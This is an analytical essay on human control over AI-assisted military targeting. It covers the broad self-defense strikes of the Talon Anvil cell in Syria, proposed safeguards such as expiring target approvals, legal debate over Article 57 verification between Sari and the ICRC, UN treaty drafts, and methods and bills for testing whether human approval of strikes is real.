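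A planned strike had to pass several time-consuming checks. People close to the fighting could approve a strike in self-defense much faster, because soldiers under fire cannot wait for a headquarters to review it. American rules of engagement permit self-defense against a hostile act and against "hostile intent", meaning the threat of imminent force. Under these rules, imminent need not mean immediate. In Syria the rules also permitted strikes in response to attacks on the local militias fighting alongside the Americans.

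Each part of this is sensible, but together the parts leave a lot of room for interpretation. Suppose the cell kills a gunman who is firing at an allied militia. The next day, it destroys a car full of armed men driving towards the militia before they can open fire. A week later, a car leaves a house ten miles away that ISIS uses, and it might be heading for the militia. Each case looks much like the one before, but by the third nobody is attacking anyone, and the cell may not know who is in the car.

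A former officer who had deployed with the task force that included Talon Anvil said it did read the rules this broadly, so a car driving miles from friendly forces could in some cases count as a threat. An Air Force officer who reviewed the strikes told the Times that by late 2018 the task force was claiming self-defense for about 80 percent of the strikes it called in.

The 80 percent alone does not prove abuse, because the Americans' allies were on the offensive and often under fire, so many strikes would be defensive under any definition. Stronger evidence comes from two former members of the task force, who said the cell claimed self-defense even when its targets were miles from any fighting. Other people who worked with the cell described pilots who refused to drop bombs and CIA officers who complained to the cell's superiors. In one case, they said, the cell killed three unarmed men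 with bags in an olive grove, nowhere near a battle.

Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Pentagon, told the Times that the rate in Syria was ten times that of similar operations he had tracked in Afghanistan. Heavier fighting in towns may explain part of that gap. Video could have settled some individual cases, but Air Force personnel said the cell began pointing drone cameras away from targets shortly before impact.

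#### What the reviews found

The most scrutinized strike took place at Baghuz, the last ISIS stronghold in Syria, on March 18, 2019. The task force called in bombs on a crowd beside the Euphrates and classed the strike as self-defense because an allied militia had reported being under attack. The task force's drone had a standard-definition camera. A second American drone with a better camera showed women and children, but the task force apparently did not know that drone was there. An initial assessment put the dead at about 70. An Air Force lawyer reported a possible war crime, and the inquiries that followed stalled.

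Central Command acknowledged the strike only in November 2021, when the Times was about to publish. It said that 80 people had died, of whom 16 were fighters, four were civilians and 60 could not be identified as either. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then ordered a new review under General Michael Garrett. In May 2022 Garrett concluded that the strike had killed 52 fighters and four civilians, and that the ground commander had broken neither the law of war nor the rules of engagement. He faulted several levels of command for how they had reported and investigated the strike, but the Pentagon punished nobody.

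On the wider pattern, several current and former special operations officers denied that the cell had been reckless, and Central Command declined to comment. General Stephen Townsend, who led the campaign in 2016 and 2017, attributed civilian deaths to "the misfortunes of war" and rejected the charge that commanders had not cared. Austin also ordered the Pentagon's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm.

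Garrett examined one strike and asked whether the commander, given what he knew, had followed the rules. That is a fair way to decide whether to punish somebody, but it cannot show whether a unit is applying a category more broadly than intended, because a strike can comply with the rules as the unit has come to read them. To find that out, an investigator would have to check a few hundred self-defense strikes for how far each target was from friendly forces and whether anyone was shooting. The Pentagon has not published such a review of Talon Anvil.

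### Safeguards and what they cost

Armies could attach an expiry date to each target and each category, after which nobody may strike without a renewal. An entry that nobody has time to check would then drop off the list instead of staying on it. The approval period should depend on how quickly that kind of target changes. The main drawback, apart from the analysts' hours, is that approvals will sometimes lapse at a bad moment. If 300 entries for air-defence radars expire the night before an attack, pilots may have to fly past radars they are not allowed to bomb. A commander could have the power to extend an approval for a few days, as long as the extension is recorded under the commander's name and cannot be repeated indefinitely.

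Forced re-vetting just before a strike catches changes that occur between renewals. It takes time, which the commanders at Central Command thought they did not have. But if 300 of 1,000 first-day targets carried a warning and each took an hour to recheck, thirty analysts could finish in ten hours. The commander could also strike the other 700 first and leave the 300 for later in the week. Delay loses the advantage of surprise, which matters for a headquarters full of officers, who will leave as soon as the bombing starts. Surprise matters much less when the target is the building itself, and delay also gives civilians time to leave. When the missiles hit the school in Minab, the staff had already announced that it was closing and parents were on their way to collect their children, so a day's delay would probably have spared nearly all of them.

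The speed of the strikes may also have achieved little. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region almost nine months later. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

The warnings about Iranian targets were easy to ignore because the strikes could go ahead without anyone answering them. A platform could instead refuse to release a target until somebody enters who rechecked it, when, and from what source. Officers would still need a way to override the block in an emergency, but if it appears too often, say for 60 percent of entries, most officers will soon override it by habit or record checks they haven't made. So somebody has to set the block to stop only the riskiest entries, such as old ones in built-up areas,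 and count how often each command overrides it.

Software may help to find those entries. After the strike on the school, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times suggested automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps. This would be a simple independent check, since the target database does not draw on those services. Such a tool could also do harm if officers take the lack of a warning as proof that a target is sound, as some Central Command staff seem to have done before the tool existed. Officers would need to know how many known schools and clinics the tool misses in tests.

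Each category of target also needs a named owner who receives reports of changes and acts on them. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 recorded them, but no particular person had the job of acting on such a note. With a named owner, the analyst would have known whom to call, and investigators would later know whom to ask. Finding these owners could be difficult. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that as early as 2017 he could barely fill targeting jobs. The owner should also come from outside the unit that carries out the strikes, because a unit that benefits from a broad reading of its category is unlikely to narrow it.

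For self-defense, an army can let the strike go ahead, have a higher headquarters review it the next day, and return the authority to that headquarters automatically if conditions change. An expiry date on each target would be useless because the targets are minutes old, and waiting for a general's approval would endanger soldiers under fire. Suppose a cell makes 100 strikes a month and classes 20 of them as self-defense. If that number rises to 80, either the enemy is attacking four times as often or the cell has begun to use the label differently. The army could order that once the self-defense share passes 50 percent, the cell keeps its authority only for targets within two miles of friendly forces, and a general approves the rest until somebody has found out which explanation is right.

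Similar triggers could apply to other categories. An approval to strike trucks on a road might go back to headquarters after a ceasefire, after displaced families return to villages along the road, or after the first strike that hits the wrong vehicle. Each trigger will sometimes stop a unit that was doing nothing wrong, and an enemy who learns of one may try to set it off. The wrong-vehicle trigger also depends on somebody checking what the strikes hit. A cell that turns its cameras away before impact will never set off that trigger, so missing video should also send the approval back.

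## Whether the law of war requires a human decision on each target

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires anyone who plans or orders an attack to do everything feasible to confirm that the target is a military objective and that no other rule protects it. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but this duty is also customary law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty.

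When headquarters approves strikes on rocket launchers along a road, it has verified that rocket launchers are lawful targets. If that satisfies Article 57, the colonel has very little left to do under the law. But Article 57 may also require someone to verify each truck, in which case the category approval is only the first step.

### How much checking is feasible

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) explains how the word "feasible" got into the rule. One 1973 draft by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified military objectives. British delegates thought this unrealistic, and governments settled on "feasible", meaning what is practicable in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations. So an attacker who does everything feasible and still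 hits a plumber's truck has not broken this rule.

What is feasible depends on factors such as how many reconnaissance aircraft are available and how much danger soldiers would face in taking a closer look. An army could abuse this by employing too few analysts and then claiming that more checking was not feasible. Sari cites Kimberley Trapp, who argues that the Protocol obliges states to build up their means of gathering information in proportion to their resources. If Trapp is right, a rich country that cuts the staff who check targets just before a war may have a legal problem as well as a practical one.

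Governments also disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Under the British manual, a target gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. Norway requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation.

Norway's standard is the easiest to apply to a list made by software. In the earlier example of a region with a million adults, 79 percent of the people on the strict cutoff's list belonged to the armed group. If every member were a lawful target, a name picked from that list would meet the standard. A name from the looser cutoff's list would not, because only 49 percent of the people on it were members. The people whom the looser cutoff added would fall far short of the standard, because only about 6 percent of them were members. Even with the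 79 percent list, an army must still do whatever further checking is feasible. A half-hour check against an independent source often will be feasible when the target sleeps in the same house every night.

Most states now hold that the duty to verify targets extends below the higher levels of command, although Switzerland and Austria argued at the conference that drafted the Protocol that it could realistically concern only those levels. The British manual extends the duty down to a single soldier, provided the soldier has some discretion in how to carry out the attack. On that view, both the headquarters that planned the truck strikes and the colonel who signs for one of them have to verify the target, and neither can assume that the other has done it.

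### Sari's argument that the duty follows the actual target

Sari starts from NATO's targeting cycle, which narrows a large pool of possible targets in stages until a crew confirms that the building below is the one on the list. An autonomous weapon takes over only some of the last stages, because people have already chosen the category and written the target profile.

Verification runs through the same stages, and Sari divides it into four elements:

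- gathering information about a possible target;
- judging how reliable the information is;
- legal characterization, which means deciding whether such a person or object is a lawful target;
- individuation, which means picking out the particular person or object that the force is about to strike and confirming that the other three findings apply to it.

Headquarters can legally classify rocket launchers as military objectives three weeks in advance, but it cannot identify a particular launcher before anyone has found the vehicle. As Sari points out, an attacker who knows that rocket launchers are military objectives still doesn't know whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry.

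Sari argues, with a good deal of evidence, that Article 57 requires attackers to verify more than a target's category. The article concerns "the objectives to be attacked", and a 1958 ICRC draft already required attackers to make sure that these were "duly identified". Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, a place on an approved target list is not sufficient verification. Forces must also have current intelligence and keep reassessing the target until they attack.

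Courts have reasoned in the same way. A UN tribunal considering the 1991 shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town by Yugoslav forces did not accept a bare assertion that enemy troops might have been inside the walls. It looked for credible intelligence about the place. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general who besieged Sarajevo, the appeal judges asked whom each attack had targeted instead of relying on the character of the zone where it took place. The same reasoning would apply to even the best signatures Heller examined, such as "handling explosives", because a signature has to be true of the particular person targeted.

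Sari concludes that nobody can finish verifying a target when they activate a weapon that selects its own targets. The duty to verify remains unfinished until the weapon or a person has selected a target.

This also delays other legal duties, since nobody can judge proportionality properly without knowing which truck it is and who is near it. Sari sees three ways to handle this. The weapon can send its pictures to a person, who decides, but this slows the attack. The weapon can assess proportionality by itself, which nearly everyone considers beyond current systems. Or its designers can make it break off whenever it detects anything civilian nearby, but this makes it much less useful.

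### A radar hunter, a searching bomb and the colonel

Sari uses two example weapons to show how the four elements can be divided between people and machines. The first is modelled on the Harpy, an Israeli anti-radar weapon, which compares each signal it detects with a stored library of signals from hostile air-defence systems and dives at the radar if it finds a match. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the weapon calls off the attack. People have decided beforehand that such radars are lawful targets, which signals belong in the library and how close a match must be. The weapon gathers the signals, compares them and picks out one radar. Its contribution is modest because the category is defined by the signal it matches.

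The second is modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can recognize targets through its camera. An operator normally assigns each bomb a particular target. The manufacturer says the user's rules determine whether a bomb that cannot find its target may attack another one. Sari imagines a more independent version that searches an area for two categories of target, mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, whose positions are unknown at launch. It classifies what it finds, ranks the matches, divides the attack among them, and tracks each chosen vehicle until impact.

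This weapon does more of the verifying because it must both recognize a vehicle and track the right one until it hits it. It recognizes the vehicle by features it has learned from pictures. These stand in for the features that matter legally, so the reliability of the verification depends on how well the two correspond. If the weapon could adjust its own target profiles as it learned, it would begin to take over the legal characterization too.

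The table adds the colonel from the truck example for comparison.

| Element | Harpy type | Searching bomb | The colonel's truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Weapon detects radar signals | Weapon's camera searches the area | Drone crew and software |
| Judging reliability | Weapon, to a standard people set | Weapon, using learned features | Software scores the match; the colonel may question it |
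| Legal characterization | People, before launch | People, before launch | Headquarters, three weeks earlier |
| Individuation | Weapon | Weapon, which also ranks and tracks | Software proposes; the colonel confirms |

Sari's argument concerns autonomous weapons, but it applies even more strongly to the colonel. The person who launches a Harpy cannot examine a radar that nobody has found. The colonel can see the truck on a screen and is deciding whether to attack it, so Article 57 requires the colonel to do everything feasible to find out what it is. An order from headquarters to approve anything the software matches would not remove that duty. If the colonel could check with a second source by phone and the truck is not about to fire, signing without calling probably breaks the rule, even if the truck turns out to carry rockets.

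### The ICRC's view that people must decide before launch

The ICRC, which promotes the law of war and helps victims of war, reads the same rules differently. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to machines, though machines may perform technical tasks. An autonomous weapon by definition chooses and strikes targets without further human intervention, so people have to make the legal assessments before they switch it on.

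At that moment, in the ICRC's view, the user must foresee every strike the weapon might make, throughout the whole area and for as long as it is active, and be satisfied that each would be lawful, allowing for any reasonably foreseeable change. This is possible only under tight limits, so the ICRC wants a treaty that would confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships, and to situations with no civilians present. The treaty would also limit how long, how widely and on what scale the weapons may operate, and ban their use against people.

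Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature matters most for category approval. A tank remains a military objective from one day to the next, but a civilian bus that is a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front may be back on its usual route the next day, looking exactly the same. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that targets utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Civilians fleeing in similar trucks could easily trigger it. If the user could reasonably expect this, the attack would be indiscriminate and therefore unlawful, whichever truck the weapon hit.

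People are even harder to describe in advance. A soldier bending to put down a rifle and surrender may look to a sensor much like one who is about to raise it and shoot.

Sari thinks the ICRC's position implies a conclusion that the ICRC itself does not draw. If people must complete every legal assessment before launch, and cannot single out individual targets before launch, then no autonomous weapon can ever be lawful. The alternative is to accept that machines may do some of the legal assessment. Sari argues that Article 57 determines who is responsible for the checks but leaves them free to choose their tools. A weapon that does not fire when its confidence falls below a set level gives the target the benefit of the doubt, as the law requires.

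The ICRC could reply that a person can check a whole set of possible targets without choosing one of them. Suppose a stretch of desert contains eight enemy radars and nothing else that transmits a similar signal. The person who launches a Harpy there does not know which radar it will hit, but knows that anything it could hit is a lawful target. Sari would say the weapon completes the verification when it matches a signal, while the ICRC would call the matching a technical task. In this case the disagreement makes almost no practical difference.

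On the truck road, the ICRC would not allow the launch, because ordinary trucks might trigger the weapon. Sari would allow it if the weapon could tell launchers from other trucks reliably enough, or if a person looked before it fired. If a person could check more reliably than the machine, Sari thinks Article 57 requires a person to do so, other things being equal. But if human checking would take so long that the strike would no longer be useful, a good enough machine could do all the checking, provided that the military benefit outweighed the likely harm.

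Sari has the stronger logical argument, since nobody can verify an object before finding it. In practice, though, Sari's condition rules out much of what the ICRC wants to ban. For example, software with an error rate like Maven's is far too inaccurate for a weapon that searches a public road by itself.

The ICRC also says that using an autonomous weapon cannot by itself excuse the lack of a precaution. Otherwise, Sari's emphasis on speed could let an army choose a weapon too fast for anyone to supervise and then claim that supervision was not feasible. If a slower weapon would have let a person stop the strike or warn civilians, the law may require the slower weapon. The same reasoning would apply to an army that approves 1,000 strikes in a day for no pressing reason and then has no time to check them.

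Despite their differences, neither Sari nor the ICRC thinks approving a category is enough. The ICRC adds that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own. The law therefore requires each target to be verified, but lawyers still disagree about whether a human must always do it.

### What counts as one attack

Proportionality applies to "an attack", so the scope of an approval depends partly on how much violence counts as one attack. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, but this definition does not settle whether twelve strikes over ten nights are one attack or twelve.

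Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, have declared that they judge military advantage by the attack as a whole and not by isolated parts. The United States takes a similar position in its law of war manual. This makes sense because the value of one strike can depend on the others. Suppose a commander wants to destroy eight radars so that bombers can get through, and expects each strike to kill two civilians. Destroying one radar achieves little if the other seven still cover the route, so two deaths might be excessive. Destroying all eight opens the route, which might justify sixteen deaths.

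The ICRC accepts this kind of reasoning when the strikes belong together, as in a concerted attack on an air-defence system. But the attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits. If the strikes are not connected in this way, a commander has to judge the advantage of each one separately.

The trucks probably have no such connection, since each launcher is dangerous on its own and destroying one does not depend on destroying the next. If headquarters could treat the ten nights as one attack anyway, it could pool the civilian harm. The order allowed three expected deaths per strike, or 36 for twelve strikes. Suppose eleven trucks are in open country with no civilians nearby and the twelfth is beside a clinic, where a strike would probably kill nine people. Nine is far below 36, so the operation would pass if assessed as a whole, although no careful officer would approve the strike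 beside the clinic by itself.

Lawyers also disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, much as some rules on mines apply from the moment soldiers lay them. On that view, whoever activates the weapon is responsible for assessing all twelve strikes. Sari thinks that the proportionality rule applies only once there is an actual target, so the assessment has to wait until the weapon finds one. This approach is more faithful to the facts of each strike, but there may be nobody watching when the assessment has to be made.

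### The Pentagon's directive and the UN draft

Neither reading of Article 57 is specific enough for an engineer to build from, so governments have tried to write more detailed rules. The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Under the 2023 version, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, but that phrase is unclear, so it is also unclear which weapons are exempt.

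An operator who sees six launchers in a field and sends a weapon to destroy them has chosen the targets in any ordinary sense. But if "any launcher on this road during the next ten nights" also counts as a specific group, an operator can select targets that nobody has seen, and a weapon that searches for them is exempt from the review. Sari quotes an American paper for the UN talks that fits the narrower reading. It describes operators who fire a homing missile when they expect it to find the target they intend to strike.

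The UN talks take place in the GGE on LAWS, an expert group under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that has spent several years drafting possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons. Under its draft of June 5, 2026, which Sari quotes, such a weapon can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operating it. The draft still covers a weapon if a person has designed or programmed a set of potential targets or their characteristics. The order for ten nights on the road would therefore be covered, because headquarters has only described the trucks.

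But the June draft also excludes a weapon when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". The March wording covered only specific targets, and adding groups brings the draft closer to the American directive. A weapon used against the six launchers in the field would be excluded under either. A harder case is an order to destroy the launchers of a named enemy battalion, wherever they are. Somebody has determined the group before anyone has found a launcher in it, and a government that wanted to avoid the rules could argue that determining the group is enough.

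Weapons that fall within the definition would face limits much like those of an engagement envelope. Under the December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects. The text gives no figures, so ten nights on one road and six months across a province would both count as limits, but the second would satisfy the wording only if someone could really foresee what the weapon would hit.

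The later drafts kept a set of practical measures for human control but dropped one important restriction. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC objected that the July draft no longer confined these weapons to objects that are military by nature. The July draft also contained no ban on targeting people, but the ICRC still considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a further draft from September 3 and then a final report.

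### Human approval in name only

The June draft would not cover the colonel's software, because a decision-support system is not a weapon. The draft would probably still not cover the software if it were connected directly to a missile, as long as the colonel had to press a button, because a human would then intervene before each engagement.

Some delegations saw the danger of reading "select" as giving final approval. On that reading, Sari notes, the whole system falls outside the definition even if a person merely rubber-stamps the machine's proposals. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) similarly warns that governments could use the word "identify" to narrow the definition further.

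This could give armies an incentive to add an approval button to avoid restrictions. Under the new rules, a weapon that fires by itself would need realistic testing and limits on area, time and number. The same weapon with a button might need none of these, even if the officer pressing it had 20 seconds and no other source of information. The December draft includes measures against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily, but only for weapons that meet the definition. Officers who approve each strike are most exposed to that bias, but they would not benefit from the measures.

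Sari proposes to drop "identify" and define "select" broadly, so that it includes finding and classifying targets as well as approving them. That would help, because an army could no longer claim that selecting a target consists only of clicking to approve it. It would not be enough, since the definition would still exclude any system in which a human intervenes. States would also have to agree that a person who approves a target without the time or information needed to refuse has not intervened.

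Existing law covers more than the draft does on this point. Article 57 applies to anyone who decides on an attack, whatever software proposed it, so an officer who approves targets by habit is not exempt. But a breach is hard to prove when nobody outside the army knows what the officer saw or what else the officer could feasibly have done.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, reports that by August 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. They included 66 of the 128 parties to the CCW, just over half. But the CCW works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision.

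In September the expert group adopted a report. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes it as heavily watered down and blames both countries for weakening it. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for binding rules.

The parties met in Geneva in the third week of November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a set of rules, and a clear majority initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. According to Løvold, Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its delegation reportedly said later that it had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. Supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia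 reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen as falling short. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

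ThePrint reported in March that both governments oppose new binding instruments because they consider existing law sufficient. They are right that existing law applies, and Article 57 is demanding if an army takes it seriously. But Sari and the ICRC disagree on whether a machine may complete the verification. Two armies are unlikely to agree either, and each will be tempted to choose the reading that suits its weapons.

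States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as was done for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. They would no longer need Russian or American consent, but neither country has joined the mine ban, and both would probably stay out of this treaty too.

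## Testing whether human approval is real control

Article 57 binds even an officer who approves strikes out of habit, but the officer's signature does not show whether anybody checked the target. To find out, an inspector needs both the records of ordinary strikes and tests in which somebody already knows which targets are wrong.

### Five figures from ordinary strikes

The refusal rate is the easiest figure to collect and probably also the easiest to misread. Suppose two units each receive 1,000 proposed targets and refuse 20.

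| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags among the 1,000 | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong flags refused | 18 | 16 |
| Correct targets refused | 2 | 4 |
| Strikes that go ahead | 980 | 980 |
| Strikes on wrong targets | 2 | 184 |

Two units can both refuse 2 percent of proposed strikes even if Unit A has excellent software and attentive officers, while Unit B's officers approve 184 of 200 wrongly flagged targets. To tell the units apart, separate analysts could investigate a random sample of each unit's proposals, including refused ones, without knowing what the officers decided. An inspector should also count the strikes that officers changed. A colonel who delays a strike until the target reaches open road, or picks a smaller warhead, has controlled the strike, but the refusal rate counts it as an approval.

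Time per decision can show that an officer did not check a target, but not that the officer did. If calling a second source takes ten minutes, an officer who approved in 20 seconds did not call one, though somebody else may have done so earlier. An officer who took ten minutes may have only reread the same file. Averages can also hide very short decisions. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each of 90 targets and 47 minutes on each of another ten averages five minutes per target. It is more useful to count the approvals that took less time than the quickest real check.

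The share of approvals that used an independent check is a better measure of control, provided that somebody traces each source back to its origin. An intelligence report doesn't independently confirm a drone video if the report's author relied on the same video. The inspector should also check how often the second source contradicted the software. If 10 percent of 1,000 flags are wrong and the check can catch 60 percent of those, there should be about 60 contradictions. If a unit reports none in 1,000 checks, either its software makes very few errors or its checks fail to catch them.

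The reasons officers give for refusing strikes can show whether they are using judgment. An officer who refuses only when estimated civilian harm exceeds the allowance, or when a truck is outside the permitted area, is applying limits that software could apply alone. Refusing because a phone call contradicted the target's label, or because destroying one launcher was not worth two lives, takes judgment. But if officers pick their reasons from a menu, they may choose whichever needs the least explaining, such as "bad weather", which nobody at headquarters disputes.

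The number of errors a command finds after its strikes depends on how many strikes it investigates. Suppose two commands each carry out 200 strikes, 20 of them on the wrong target. One investigates 160 strikes and finds 16 errors, and the other investigates ten and finds one. The second command looks 16 times better. Reporting errors per strike investigated corrects this, but only if investigators choose the strikes at random. If they investigate only where relatives or reporters complain, they will miss errors in places that reporters cannot reach.

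An army should not set a quota for any of these figures. If officers learn that inspectors expect them to refuse 5 percent of proposals, they will refuse 5 percent, and some will pick which proposals to refuse more or less at random.

### Tests with planted errors

The hardest part of testing is finding out which flags were wrong. In an exercise, testers can avoid this problem by mixing deliberately wrong files with correct ones and counting how many of the wrong ones the officers refuse.

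If officers miss 5 percent of such cases, their chance of catching every one of *n* planted cases is:

chance of a perfect score = 0.95^n

Officers who miss 5 percent of cases have a 4.8 percent chance of catching all 59. So if the officers catch all 59, the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 percent. If the officers miss one, the testers need 93 cases to support the same claim. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 percent, with the same confidence, takes 299 cases without a miss.

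A group's result can hide a careless officer. If ten officers share the 59 planted errors, each sees about six, and an officer who misses one in five still has a 26 percent chance of catching all six. The testers must also count how many correct targets the officers refuse, because an officer who refuses every target catches every planted error.

A perfect score also applies only to errors like the planted ones. Suppose testers plant obvious errors, such as a hospital with a red cross on its roof labeled as a barracks, and officers catch 95 percent of them. In the same month, the officers reject 38 targets that really were flagged by mistake. Their records don't show how many other real errors they missed. If they catch real errors as often as planted ones, there were 40 and two got through. If real errors are subtler and they catch only 40 percent, there were 95 and 57 got through.

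The best source of subtle cases is probably an army's own mistakes, with the names and places changed. Testers could use a base with a playground visible in one corner of an old satellite picture, a reporter who travels like a courier, or a militant's phone that his brother now carries. The file may not show that the phone has changed hands, so an officer can catch that mistake only by asking for more information. The exercise therefore has to let officers request a live picture or a recent call, and the testers should record who asks.

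A related test measures how much the software's label influences the decision. Two groups of officers get the same 40 files, but only one group sees the label "rocket launcher, 94 percent". If that group approves 36 strikes and the other approves 22, the label probably accounts for about 14 approvals. Some of those 14 may be correct, because the label is also evidence. If the testers use files whose labels they know to be wrong, any extra approvals are mistakes.

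### Planted images in airport screening

Airports have used planted errors for more than two decades. In a method called threat image projection, X-ray machines occasionally insert a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. A message then tells the screener either that the threat they reported was a test or that they missed one. Supervisors get a record of each screener's catches, and screeners get regular practice at finding things that rarely turn up in real luggage.

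The practice matters because people are bad at finding rare things. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of bags. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. A later study found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners.

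As targeting software improves, wrong flags become rarer and officers may miss a larger share of them, so better software may not make their job easier. For the same reason, an exercise in which half the files are wrong will make officers look better at catching errors than they are. To plant 59 errors at a rate of one in 100, testers need 5,900 files. At 14 minutes per file, the time ten approvers would have had on the first day of the Iran campaign, reviewing them would take nearly 1,400 hours, compared with about 28 hours if half the files were wrong.

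Inserting test images into X-ray scans did not make American checkpoints secure. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got fake weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body scanners and hand searches, so the X-ray screeners were not responsible for every failure. But the investigators were trying to beat the system, whereas a test image is simply taken from a library and shown on the screen. An army would need both kinds of test, with one team inserting routine errors and another trying to get a bad target approved in any way a real mistake could get through.

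At an airport, missing a test image does no harm, and catching one delays a bag. A planted file in a live strike system could kill people if the software meant to block the strike failed. Exercises are safer, but the officers know that they are being watched and that nobody will die.

### The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act

U.S. House members from both parties introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* in July, and the House referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The bill would require the Pentagon to identify who authorizes, supervises and can stop each use of force that involves an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled system. For intentionally lethal uses, it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* describes this as ensuring that humans make the final decision,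 but the word "or" might allow a commander to supervise strikes without approving each one.

The most useful provision would require officers to verify targets against a second source for five years after the bill becomes law. The bill accepts any source or data "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence", so an AI analysis with a paragraph added by a person might qualify. Axios describes the requirement more strictly, as a "non-AI source".

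A larger problem is that the bill requires a second source that AI did not produce, when it should require one that the sorting system had not already used. Raw drone video qualifies, even if the software found the target in that same video. So does an old database entry that a person typed in. At Minab, an officer who compared Maven's recommendation with the official target database would have had a human-made second source, but it would have wrongly confirmed that the school was a military site. The bill would not count a separate AI system's analysis of a new satellite picture, although the picture might have shown the playground.

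The bill gives no reason for the five-year limit. The sponsors may expect the software to improve, but if officers behave like Wolfe's volunteers, they may need a second source more when errors are rare.

The bill exempts any "United States missile defense system" from the second-source requirement, whatever the target. That makes sense when a missile is seconds away, but it also means the bill would not have required a second source before either of the Patriot shots that destroyed allied aircraft in 2003. A narrower exemption could cover only engagements that leave no time to check.

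The bill would require the Pentagon to report within a year how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force. Congress could not judge the procedures from this count of refusals alone. Stopping 200 strikes would look like a serious military setback if all the targets were real launchers, but a major success if they were all civilian trucks. The bill should also require the Pentagon to report how many of the prevented strikes would have hit the wrong target.

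### The defense bills

Congress is more likely to act through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version in June. According to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, that version would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Just Security adds that the text covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, and requires training in how to question and override a system.

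Those records could supply several of the five figures, depending on how the Pentagon defines the details. A log of why the software chose a truck doesn't record what the officer looked at before approving the strike. The repository would be much more valuable if it counted wrong flags that officers caught as near misses. If it counts only malfunctions, it will leave out cases where the software worked as designed and the officer trusted it too much. Just Security found that gap in most of the Senate proposals, few of which require anyone to report civilian harm or overreliance on machines.

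The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It orders an update of Directive 3000.09 to cover systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. That would include the colonel's software, which the UN draft leaves out. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls this a "big change". He says the many specialists on a conventional planning staff check one another's work, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan. If so, the tests have to replace some of the specialists' checks.

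None of the bills appears to explicitly require planted errors, but Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) comes close. It would give the Pentagon's test office 18 months to publish standards for testing AI in autonomous weapons, with benchmarks for "human-machine team performance". Measuring that would probably require cases whose answers the testers know. But the benchmarks would apply to autonomous weapons, so they might not cover software that only proposes targets. The Senate committee adopted large parts of Kelly's bill, according to Liang.

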